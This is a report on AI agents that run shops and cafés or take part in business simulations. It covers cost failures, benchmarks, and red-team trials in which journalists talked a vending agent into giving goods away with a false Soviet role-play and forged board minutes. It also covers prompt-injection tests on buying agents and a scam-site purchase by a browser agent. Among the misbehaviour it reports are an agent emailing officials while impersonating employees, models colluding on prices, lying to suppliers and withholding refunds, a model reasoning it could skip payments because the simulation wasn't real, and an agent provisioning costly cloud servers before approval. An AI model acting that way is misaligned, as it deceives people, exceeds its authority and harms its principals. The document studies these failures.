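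Forgetting doesn't explain why Mona ordered eggs, because even one order is a mistake for a café that can't cook them. When the staff told Mona this, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona didn't know things a person would learn by being in the kitchen, such as what the café can cook, how much fits in a cupboard and how quickly the baristas use up a box of gloves. Mona also sent the police a sketch of the café's outdoor seating without ever having seen the street, and the police returned the application for changes.

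Mona didn't need to see the kitchen to work out that canned tomatoes are too soft and wet for a fresh sandwich. A language model would very probably say so if asked. Mona chose canned tomatoes because fresh ones spoiled, without checking whether they suited the sandwiches.

An inventory system that lists the kitchen's equipment and past orders would help with the eggs and the gloves. It wouldn't help with the tomatoes unless it also required Mona to name the dish each ingredient was for. Anthropic used a similar mandatory check in Project Vend to stop its agent from inventing prices.

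Mona could also have asked the baristas before ordering, since they knew the kitchen and were already on Slack. But an agent asks only when it notices that it doesn't know something. Weighing the expected loss against the effort of asking has the same problem, because the agent has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Mona apparently saw no reason for doubt, so it would have put the expected loss close to zero. It is safer to require an agent that can't see the premises to ask about every new kind of product, however confident it is.

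### How well the café has done

Some have described the café's business as booming, while *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days.

Both descriptions can be accurate if they refer to different periods. By 12 May at the latest, the café had taken more than $5,700, or at least $200 a day since it opened in mid-April. At $8 a purchase, that would be about 25 purchases a day, whereas fewer than ten would bring in less than $80. Press coverage of an AI-run café probably attracted visitors in the spring, and many had little reason to return once they had spoken to Mona on the café's telephone.

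Despite busy weeks, the café had lost money by May, when less than $5,000 of its original budget remained. If it had added its takings to that budget, it had spent about $21,700 and lost $16,000. If it kept the takings in a separate account, the loss was closer to $10,300. Some of the spending was on one-time setup costs, so the early loss is a poor guide to an ordinary month.

More seriously, Tuutti found that the cost of running Mona's model matches or exceeds the café's revenue on many days. On those days, the café would make no profit even if the coffee were free and the baristas worked without pay, so the prices Mona negotiates hardly matter.

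A human manager could cost more or less than Mona, depending on how much management a café with ten customers needs. If the café takes in $72 a day and Mona costs the same, a full-time manager earning $150 a day would lose the café more money. An owner who spent an hour a day on orders and schedules, and valued that hour at $30, would cost less.

### The missing human comparison

A new shop in an expensive district often loses money in its first weeks, whoever runs it. Working out how much of a loss is due to the agent would require knowing what a competent person would have achieved with the same premises, budget and customers. Neither Andon Market nor Andon Café has such a comparison, so the table's judgments about individual costs are based on what a careful manager would probably have done.

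| Cost or loss | Who made the decision | Would a human manager probably have had it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of $7,500 a month | People at Andon Labs | Yes |
| The café's setup costs | Mona, within the given budget | Mostly |
| Slow sales in the first weeks | Nobody | Probably, though with different stock |
| Some leftover bread | Mona | Yes |
| Surplus candles | Luna | Perhaps, but in smaller numbers |
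| Days without staff at the shop | Luna | Rarely |
| Ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours | Mona | No |
| Electricity contract without a price comparison | Mona | Less likely, with access to BankID |
| Eggs and canned tomatoes | Mona | No |

The first row contains the largest identifiable cost, the rent, and the last row contains the most quoted mistakes. The agents may still be at fault, because poor buying also causes losses that no list includes, such as the sales a shop misses when it stocks unwanted candles instead of better goods. A comparison with humans would help estimate those lost sales.

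The simplest comparison would use several pairs of similar shops on similar streets, with a human manager in one shop of each pair and an agent in the other. With only one pair, a single good employee or a building site next door could decide the result. Publicity would also distort sales, because people visit an AI-run shop to see the AI. Andon Labs could measure sales only after the novelty had worn off, or not tell customers who chose the stock.

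Andon Labs may also benefit from these businesses without making a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market other than marketing Andon Labs. Even a critical article brings the company attention, and $13,000 would be a low price for coverage in Bloomberg and the New York Times. Andon Labs says it aims to test agents with real tools and money, and such a test can succeed even if the shop fails. Whether the purpose is marketing or testing, the company has less reason than an ordinary owner to step in when an agent buys too many candles.

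### How Vending-Bench works

Simulations avoid some of these problems because every model can start with the same business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business, and Anthropic describes Project Vend as the logical next step from it. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day to run the machine. It has to find suppliers, order by email, wait for deliveries, restock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Sales depend on factors such as price, weekday and weather. A run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. In the original version, the score was the agent's net worth, including the value of unsold goods.

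Each task is easy, but the agent has to keep them consistent for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average in the 2025 paper, about $2,200, but its worst run ended below its starting $500. A typical collapse began when an agent believed a delivery had arrived before it had. The agent tried to stock the missing goods, failed, and strayed further from running the business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

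Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these collapses and when the context window filled up. This is evidence that limited memory alone doesn't explain what happened at the café.

For comparison, the original paper had one person do the task once, with no previous practice. That person finished with about $840, which is less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average and more than its worst run. This single result doesn't show what a skilled shopkeeper could do.

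The successor benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts for a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year. Epoch AI concludes that even the top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance, but the $63,000 is a calculated figure rather than the result of a person taking the test.

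Claude Opus 4.6's average of just over $8,000 in early 2026 is about 13 per cent of that estimate. Gemini 3 Pro multiplied its starting money about elevenfold in the simulation, while the Gemini agent in Stockholm used up most of its budget within a month. These results are compatible because the simulated machine has no baristas, no lease and a fee of $2 a day, whereas Andon Market pays about $250 a day in rent. An agent in the simulation doesn't need to know whether a kitchen has a stove, and it can do well by finding cheap drinks and restocking them regularly.

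### Lies and price agreements in the simulation

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three newer models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices when they learned they would compete on the same busy street. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. That figure isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's $8,000, because competitors change what an agent can earn.

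*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), an unsigned article, adds that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers. The article warrants some caution. For example, it calls the final balance of $11,182 a profit, but an agent that started with $500 would have made $10,682.

An agreement between competitors to keep prices high harms customers. Breaking it is dishonest towards the other business, but customers pay less. In the United States, it is illegal for competing businesses to agree on a minimum price, even if one of them never keeps to it. A shop owner whose agent made such an agreement by email could face an investigation that cost far more than the agent had earned.

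In an earlier simulation described by the Associated Press, an agent promised customers refunds and never issued them. It also lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. None of this reduces the score, which depends only on the money at the end, and each unpaid $3 refund leaves the agent's final balance $3 higher. A real customer might complain to the card company or stop buying, and the owner would have to deal with the consequences long after the year was over.

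Averages can also hide risk. Suppose one agent finishes all five runs with $8,000, while another finishes four with $14,000 and goes bankrupt in the fifth. The second agent has the higher average, $11,200, but an owner who lets it run a single shop has a one in five chance of losing everything, so a careful manager might prefer the first. The benchmark also gives the agent free use of the whole balance, so it doesn't test whether the agent would respect a spending limit or ask before making a large commitment.

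The models may behave worse in a simulation because they recognise that it isn't real. Slides from Petersson's conference talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), show Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could "reasonably skip" a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. If an agent cheats only when it believes nobody can be hurt, the benchmark exaggerates how badly it would treat real customers. An owner would then be relying on the agent to recognise when customers are real. Petersson proposes making simulations more realistic or testing agents in the real world.

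Mona's record suggests that real consequences aren't enough to prevent dishonesty. While applying for an alcohol licence, it emailed Swedish authorities in the names of Andon Labs employees because it had concluded that officials would take a request from a real person more seriously. tportal reports that Mona promised to stop after a warning but soon sent another message in a different colleague's name.

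## How agents are talked into discounts and giveaways

Some agents have shown persuadability, a tendency to drop their instructions or their principal's interest because someone asks, argues or claims authority. Reporters in one newsroom twice got an agent to make its goods free, once by inventing a company rule and once by forging board papers. Customers elsewhere got discounts just by asking.

### Persuasion and good evidence

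An agent that refused every discount would also lose money. Suppose an agent runs Nora's pet shop, and a customer sends it a photo of a torn £12 bag of cat food. The agent should lower the price, since Nora would rather sell the bag for £10 than not at all.

To distinguish this from being talked into a discount, it helps to ask whether the principal would want the change if the claim were true, and whether the agent has any reason to believe the claim besides the word of someone who would benefit. The table applies both questions to the three main ways of persuading an agent.

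| Route | Attempt to persuade the agent | Good evidence for a similar decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading or bargaining | A customer says £12 is a lot for a student and asks to pay £8 | The customer links to another shop that sells the same bag for £11 |
| False claim of authority | A customer writes that Nora has made everything free today | Nora confirms the offer from her own account |
| Deceptive offer from a seller | A wholesaler writes that vets rank its cat food first | A veterinary association publishes the ranking on its own site |

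A customer's plea usually isn't a good reason for a discount, even if it is true. The customer may well be a student, but that gives Nora no reason to charge less unless she wants to favour students. A false claim of authority would be a good reason if it were true, because an agent should follow its principal's orders, so the agent needs to establish whether it is true. The agent needs to do the same with a deceptive offer, but there the claim is about the goods or the seller, and the agent is the one paying.

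An agent needs more evidence when a mistake would lose more money. If the customer with the torn bag is lying, Nora loses £2, so a photo is enough. If the agent wrongly makes everything free, she could lose her whole stock, so it should check with her even if the message requesting the change looks genuine.

### Claudius's discount codes

Anthropic reports that employees talked Claudius, the agent that ran its office shop, into providing many discount codes during the shop's first phase in 2025. Claudius then let many other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave away some items, ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

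The agent's offers included a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees. An employee questioned whether this was wise when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". A staff discount normally makes sense because most customers still pay full price. If 99 in 100 customers got the discount and all bought the same things, the shop's average price would fall by 24.75 per cent.

A 25% discount can wipe out a small shop's profit. If an item costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, the discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to $0.25. The shop then has to sell four times as many to earn the same profit. If the full price is below $2.67, the shop loses money on every discounted sale.

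Claudius told the employee this was an excellent point, but its plan to drop the codes lasted only days.

The employee's argument gave Claudius good reason to change its mind. But Claudius may have agreed because someone asked, as it had with the discounts. An agent that gives in to whoever wrote last will accept a good argument and then drop it when the next customer asks for a code. Poor memory could also explain the return to discounts. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase, but doesn't say whether Claudius recorded the plan in its notes. In either case, removing its ability to create codes would have been more reliable than its promise.

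Employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, but it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Claude's developers train it to refuse such requests, while giving away a bag of crisps breaks no safety rule. Giving in to pleading can lose far more money when an agent controls a cryptocurrency wallet, as in the Lobstar Wilde transfer, which the next section covers.

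### The first round in the newsroom

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had been testing Claudius for months and were losing interest in tricking it. The company wanted more red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses), so it offered a vending machine to outsiders. Joanna Stern describes what happened in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

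The trial began in mid-November and lasted three weeks. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge and a touch screen, but no locks or sensors, so it relied on customers' honesty and a camera Stern had attached to the top. Claudius started with $1,000, chose the stock, set the prices and haggled with customers on Slack. Stern stocked the shelves and, in the first round, had to approve each purchase.

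This version of Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model used in Anthropic's first shop. At first, only a handful of colleagues could write to it, and it was strict with them. It said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", pointed out that selling cigarettes requires a special licence, and raised concerns about selling underwear.

Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After they had exchanged more than 140 messages over several hours, Claudius announced a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" in which everything would be free. It described the event as research into how a market works without prices.

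The giveaway was supposed to last only a day. But Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and told Claudius it was breaking that rule. He demanded that Claudius stop charging for goods, and it set all its prices to zero.

Barry's claim fails on both questions above. Claudius had only Barry's word that the rule existed, and even a real rule about disclosing identities would have given it no reason to give away crisps, only a reason to stop disclosing identities.

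Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine. All of these arrived, and it gave them away. By then, Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red.

The PlayStation is the best-known part of the story, but the free snacks are better evidence that Claudius could be persuaded. Claudius could change prices on its own, but in the first round Stern had to approve purchases, so a person presumably let the PlayStation through, perhaps to see what would happen.

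The article's headline puts the machine's losses at hundreds of dollars, but the text puts them at over $1,000. Stern doesn't explain the difference, but she mentions right after the larger figure that the newspaper returned the PlayStation. A refund of its roughly $500 price would reduce a $1,100 loss to about $600. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* gives only the larger figure and doesn't mention the return.

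### The forged board papers

After a week, the newsroom received a second version of Claudius, which ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. It came with Seymour Cash, an agent that Anthropic had introduced in its own office to supervise Claudius. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 each without Stern's approval. That limit would have kept it from buying another PlayStation on its own, but didn't prevent it from giving goods away.

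Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices and special items. Long then gave Claudius a PDF that supposedly showed the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also produced minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales.

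Claudius told Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them an apparent fraud attempt. Cash told Claudius not to accept any orders based on them until one of four people had confirmed the meeting on record. The Decoder is therefore wrong to say that the agents accepted the forged resolution without question. But after discussing the matter further with Claudius, Cash accepted the resolution, and everything was free again.

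The published messages don't show why Cash changed its position. One of the four people may have vouched for the meeting, or the agents may have come to treat it as genuine through their own messages to each other.

Cash's check was weak because it relied on a board member to confirm the meeting, and Long's forged minutes named people from the Slack channel as board members. If Cash took its four names from the minutes, the people who could confirm the meeting were named in the forgery itself. The names included Joanna and Rob, apparently Stern and Barry. Barry had already invented a rule to get free goods. A message to Andon Labs, which had set up the machine, would have been a better test.

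### A vote and an onion contract

Employees in Anthropic's own office had also made false claims of authority. Anthropic describes a vote on what to call the supervising agent, in which an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius believed this without any evidence. The employee then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir".

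Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, apparently confusing naming the chief executive with choosing one. The people running the project had to step in and give the job to Seymour Cash, as they had already planned. Claudius could easily have checked the employee's claim about the votes by asking the voters to reply in the channel.

In another case, a product engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor Cash saw a problem. Cash called the idea "brilliant" and proposed terms for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the fixed price and the actual price.

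Cash had found a price range of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound at one supplier. The shop would have owed the engineer $60 at the top of that range and received $60 from the engineer at the bottom. The shop would not have sold any onions, and Cash's terms didn't include a fee for taking on the risk.

The contract would also have been illegal under the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958. Cash cancelled the plan when another employee pointed this out.

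This was the right decision, but it resembles Claudius's response to Barry in the newsroom. In both cases, someone told an agent that a rule prohibited what it was doing, and the agent complied. Unlike the newsroom rule, the Onion Futures Act exists and anyone can look it up, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Cash did. If Cash took the employee's word, it would have been just as likely to cancel a legal contract because of an invented law.

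### What the supervisor approved

Anthropic introduced Cash partly to stop Claudius from giving so many discounts and free items. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. Cash also refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently.

Cash refused more than 100 such requests but approved about eight times as many, which implies a total of more than about 900.

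Under Cash, the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. A discount costs the shop part of the price, whereas Anthropic counts refunds and credits as entirely lost revenue. These increases are more revealing than Cash's high approval rate, which doesn't by itself prove that Cash was too lenient, because some customers probably had a good reason to ask for their money back.

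Anthropic doesn't publish the underlying numbers, but invented ones show how the total can stay about the same:

| Concession | Average cost | Number before Cash | Cost before | Number after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $1 | 50 | $50 | 10 | $10 |
| Free items | $3 | 10 | $30 | 5 | $15 |
| Refunds | $4 | 5 | $20 | 15 | $60 |
| Store credits | $4 | 5 | $20 | 10 | $40 |
| **Total** | | | **$120** | | **$125** |

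In this example, discounts almost disappear, but the shop gives up slightly more money than before. If the shop had been giving more discounts at the start, Cash would have saved it money overall. Cash may not have caused all of the fall in discounts, since Anthropic also improved its instructions to Claudius and customers were getting tired of asking for deals.

Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because the two agents ran on the same underlying model. Suppose Claudius accepts 10 of every 100 forged claims, and Cash then reviews those 10. If Cash also had a 10 per cent error rate, and its mistakes were independent of Claudius's, only one forgery in 100 would get past both. But whatever led Claudius to accept a forgery is likely to work on Cash too. If Cash accepts 80 per cent of the forgeries it reviews, eight in 100 get through, and Cash stops only two of the 10 that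 Claudius missed.

The agents could also influence each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes found that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", until stricter instructions stopped this. Such conversations may make one agent less useful as a check on the other's spending.

Cash could also make simple errors. In one message, it gave the quarter's revenue as $2,649.20, the target as $15,000 and the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small. The same message banned prices with a margin below 50 per cent, but the ban was an instruction from one model to another, so a customer could still try to argue with either. Checkout software that rejected any price below cost would have stopped the zero prices in the newsroom, whatever the agents believed about the board. It would also have blocked some sensible decisions, such as selling off sandwiches about to expire, so a person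 would need to be able to override it.

### Microsoft's test of dishonest sellers

Agents that buy things can fall for sellers' false claims. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study this. Some agents represent customers and others represent businesses. A customer's agent searches for a business, exchanges messages, receives offers and pays with simulated money. In the larger version, 100 customers look for Mexican food or a building contractor among 300 businesses.

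A customer might want empanadas from a restaurant with free parking. A purchase counts as satisfactory only if it meets every requirement. The customer's benefit is

benefit = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $20 on average, a suitable order at $18 is worth $40 − $18 = $22 to the customer. The same order from a restaurant without parking is worth −$18, because the customer has paid for something unsuitable.

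To test how well agents resist manipulation, the researchers added false or manipulative text to a business's description. Some versions included fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competing restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text that an attacker disguises as an instruction to the model. The simple form was an order to always choose this business, and the stronger one contained an emergency notice and accusations that the competitors had committed crimes. The researchers then measured how many of three possible payments, on average, went to this business and to its honest competitors.

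| Customer's model | Fake awards, fake reviews and scare stories | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger form reduced the honest businesses' average to 1.6 in the restaurant test |
| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments | The manipulative business often received every payment |
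| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Fake awards and reviews increased payments | The manipulative business often received every payment |

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter summary of the research, lists the resistant model as Sonnet 4, but the chart on the same page and the paper both list it as Sonnet 4.5.

A business could also win customers without lying, by replying quickly. When agents received several offers, they chose the first one 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never the third. Sonnet 4.5, which had ignored the fake awards, took the first offer every time in some conditions. This did no harm if the offers were equally good, but an agent that doesn't wait for the second offer can't know whether it is better, so it could buy from a more expensive seller who replied sooner.

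### Newer models as buyers

Microsoft's study used models from 2025. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers in a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers. One dishonest operator controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. When buyers' reviews had ruined a seller's reputation, the operator replaced that seller with a new identity.

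Dishonest sellers received less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue when they made up three of the twelve sellers, and between 10 and 17 per cent when they made up nine. The buyers therefore avoided most of the bad cars. But a buyer who believed the worst lies lost at least $37,500, because a poor car was worth $5,000 in the simulation and the price range for cars in mint condition started at $42,500.

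The buyers protected themselves partly by buying less. Bids per round fell from about ten to six, though partly because only three honest sellers were left. The buyers did not use the sellers' ratings systematically, even though honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings and those of dishonest sellers fell to 0.4 or 0.5 out of 1.

Karten and colleagues then instructed the buyers to be sceptical, for example by comparing each price with the claimed quality and the seller's reputation. In a market with six dishonest sellers and Gemini as the buyer, this reduced the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30 per cent in relative terms, which helped but didn't solve the problem.

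The operator in that study set out to deceive, but *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that sellers' agents also make false claims without being told to. In its simulated second-hand market, 100 agents buy from and sell to each other. The researchers gave 20 of them one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and ran the market for a week.

Under ordinary instructions, 15.4 per cent of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the researchers told the sellers to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4 per cent, and to 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. The sellers' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly because they sold items they never had.

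A deal is complete only if the buyer's agent also confirms it, so these buyers confirmed deals in which they didn't get what the seller had promised. The buyer is not always at fault, because the market offers no inspection for goods sent by post. But the agents sometimes confirmed a deal before the delivery was due, when they could have waited without losing anything.

### The fake Walmart

*Scamlexity*, by Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, describes the best-known test on the open web. Guardio's researchers used an AI tool to create a fake Walmart shop, then told Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent, to buy an Apple Watch.

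In one run, Comet found the watch, added it to the basket, filled in the address and credit card details that the browser had saved, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. It disregarded several clues that the site wasn't Walmart's. In other runs, it refused because it suspected a scam, or it asked the user to complete the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how many runs it made or how often each result occurred, so the test doesn't establish how likely this failure is.

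iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* gives a reason for caution. When the outlet tried buying things with Comet, the browser filled a basket but would not enter personal or payment details. This doesn't contradict Guardio, which had also seen Comet stop at the checkout, but nobody appears to have independently reproduced the completed purchase.

Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* points out that the researchers opened the fake shop's site before telling Comet to order. Comet could reasonably assume that its user had chosen the shop. But a person who had clicked on a misleading advertisement would also have the site open, and might be relying on the agent to notice the fraud.

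The user had given Comet permission to spend money by telling it to buy a watch, so this was a case of an agent being persuaded to misuse that permission. A confirmation step would have helped only if it had given the user new information. A request to approve "Apple Watch from Walmart" would have repeated the deception. Showing the actual web address and warning that the site was only a few days old would have given the user a reason to refuse.

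### Why the agents gave in

As with the first shop's losses, Anthropic mainly blames the agents' training to be helpful, which it suspects led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". That would explain why Claudius gave discount codes to people who had no claim to them and why Cash readily approved refunds. It doesn't explain why Claudius was strict at the start of the newsroom trial. If helpfulness were the only cause, Claudius would have offered to order the PlayStation at the first request.

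Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window may have filled up during the trial, making it harder for Claudius to keep track of its goals and rules as messages accumulated. Claudius became more lenient after 70 people started writing to it, which supports this explanation. Microsoft's study provides similar evidence. When customers' agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 4 per cent with GPT-4o.

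But persistence would also work on an agent with a perfect memory. If Long wrote 70 of the messages in her conversation with Claudius, and each had a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, she had a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁷⁰). An overfull context window is also a poor explanation for why the agents gave in to the forged board papers. Claudius and Cash had recognised the forgery and agreed on a way to check it shortly before, so that part of the conversation was unlikely to have been lost. In their earlier simulation, Andon Labs' founders had found no clear connection between a full context window and an agent's collapse.

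The agents also had no reliable way to find out who was in charge. This helps explain why false claims of authority worked, but it doesn't explain the discounts, because Claudius gave codes to customers it had identified as ordinary employees. Checking identities would not have been enough in the newsroom either, because Barry and Long wrote under their own names and lied about a rule and a board. Claudius would have needed a fixed list of people who could change its prices and an instruction to ignore pricing orders from anyone else.

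Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told The Wall Street Journal that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the one ordinary Claude users get. This may be why Claudius first refused to sell cigarettes and later offered to buy some. It explains the free snacks less convincingly, because guardrails mostly exist to prevent harm, and giving away snacks harms only the shop's owner. Anthropic also has an interest in suggesting that its commercial product would have done better. It could test this by repeating the trial with the ordinary guardrails.

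Sonnet 4.5 ignored fake awards and prompt injection in Microsoft's market but gave in to Long's forgery in the newsroom. The weaker guardrails may be part of the reason, but the tasks also differed. In Microsoft's test, the false claims were in a fixed text by a seller, whom a buyer has good reason to distrust. Long could read the agents' replies in the channel and try something else, and she presented her papers as coming from the owners of the business, whom the agents were supposed to obey.

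No single explanation covers all the cases. Training for helpfulness best explains the discounts, and the lack of a fixed chain of command best explains the board papers. Long conversations probably made both problems worse.

### Pranksters and ordinary customers

The people who tricked these agents were mostly employees of an AI company or journalists whom Anthropic had invited to try. They had plenty of time, risked nothing and enjoyed themselves. Few ordinary customers would spend hours on a trick such as convincing a vending machine's agent that the machine was Soviet. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary shop would give something away.

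Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) supports this objection. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees to approve any of them, and the participants rated the deals as fair on average. Anthropic had not encouraged anyone to cheat. Anthropic's shop also did better when its customers lost interest in pressing for deals, which suggests that losses depend heavily on who is asking.

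But a shop that is open to the public can't choose its customers, and one successful trick can affect every sale. Suppose one customer in 500 tries to manipulate the agent, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. A shop with 100 customers a day would be tricked once every 100 days on average. If that customer gets only a free drink, the owner will hardly notice. If the agent sets all its prices to zero, as Claudius did for Barry, everyone else gets free goods until someone corrects the mistake. A customer who finds a trick that works can also share it online with thousands of others.

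Unlike the journalists, real fraudsters could face prosecution, but they also have more to gain. Newer agents may be harder to fool. Vendo, the Andon Labs agent that Fortune's staff tested in 2026, did not fall for a forged letter from a hotel.

Ordinary bargaining can cost a principal money even if nobody lies. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent spoke like a cowboy down on his luck, as its principal had requested. It pleaded for a folding bike that the seller's agent had offered for around $75, and pointed out that the bike needed repairs, which was a good reason to pay less. The agents agreed on $65. In a parallel run that didn't lead to a real exchange, a weaker Claude model represented the same seller and agreed to sell the same buyer the bike for $38.

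On average across the experiment, sellers represented by the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item, and buyers represented by it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The participants didn't notice the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one.

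## Large losses from cloud bills and cryptocurrency transfers

In two cases from 2026, simple mistakes by agents involved far larger sums than the few dollars an agent loses its principal by bargaining badly over a bike. One agent repeatedly rented the same set of servers, and another sent a stranger its whole balance of a cryptocurrency instead of a small part of it. The sums grew so large because of how the agents paid.

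The loss from a mistaken card purchase at an online shop is limited because the checkout page normally shows the total before the buyer pays, and that total doesn't grow afterwards. The buyer can also often get the money back by cancelling the order, returning the goods or disputing the charge with the card issuer. The bill for rented computing power, however, keeps rising until someone stops the servers, and the sender of a cryptocurrency transfer usually can't get the money back.

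Costs that build up without a checkout can go unnoticed for a long time. *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (Jacobs) describes a project that used a Claude model to match author information with product listings. The $1.8 million was 860 per cent over budget, and nobody at Amazon noticed for five months. These figures imply a budget of about $190,000, which would have run out in about 16 days if spending was even over the five months. The article doesn't say that an agent made any of the spending decisions, but an agent with a metered account can run up costs in the same way.

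### The plan to scan DN42

DN42 is a private network where hobbyists practise the routing techniques that internet providers use. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is the first-hand account of what an agent did there, and it includes the volunteers' chat logs.

On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site where DN42's volunteers manage registrations. It said it was an AI agent whose user wanted it to join and "create an index of the network". It had until the following week, when its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, would expire. The agent said its instructions didn't let it write code in repositories, so it asked the volunteers to register it. They told it to read the guide and get its user's permission.

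The user gave permission, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance and based on Lan Tian's account. The agent then submitted a registration request with a plan to scan the network every hour. For the scans, it rented five large AWS servers with 48 virtual processors each, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It also added load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand.

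The agent's plan to scan a block of about 2¹²⁰ addresses at 100 gigabits per second couldn't work. One volunteer estimated that scanning a section with 2⁶⁴ addresses would take on the order of a thousand years, and the block contains about 72 quadrillion such sections. Hourly scans at that speed would also have overwhelmed members whose connections carried at most one gigabit per second. DN42 doesn't forbid scanning, but Lan Tian explains that members usually announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. The community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have handled the job.

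The agent also rented the servers too early, before the volunteers had approved its registration. It repeatedly reminded them that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". It had the information it needed to see the problem, but it used the rising cost to press the volunteers to hurry. A careful human assistant would have shut the servers down until DN42 approved the registration.

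After seeing the plan, the volunteers set out to waste the agent's tokens and its operator's AWS money. For example, they asked it to calculate how long its scan would take and got it to build a website listing members' "happiness level". This may have added to the bill, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

### How the bill grew

The operator noticed several charges on their card and stopped the agent after about a day. The bill was $6,531.30, or about $272 an hour over 24 hours. The five planned servers can't account for that much, because if each cost $2.50 an hour, the total for the day would have been $300.

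The operator later said that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same CloudFormation template, a file that AWS uses to build a set of resources. Each deployment added another set of servers, load balancers and functions. No hourly record of the costs is public, but a hypothetical example shows how they could have grown. Suppose one set cost $22 an hour, and the agent added a set at the start of every hour.

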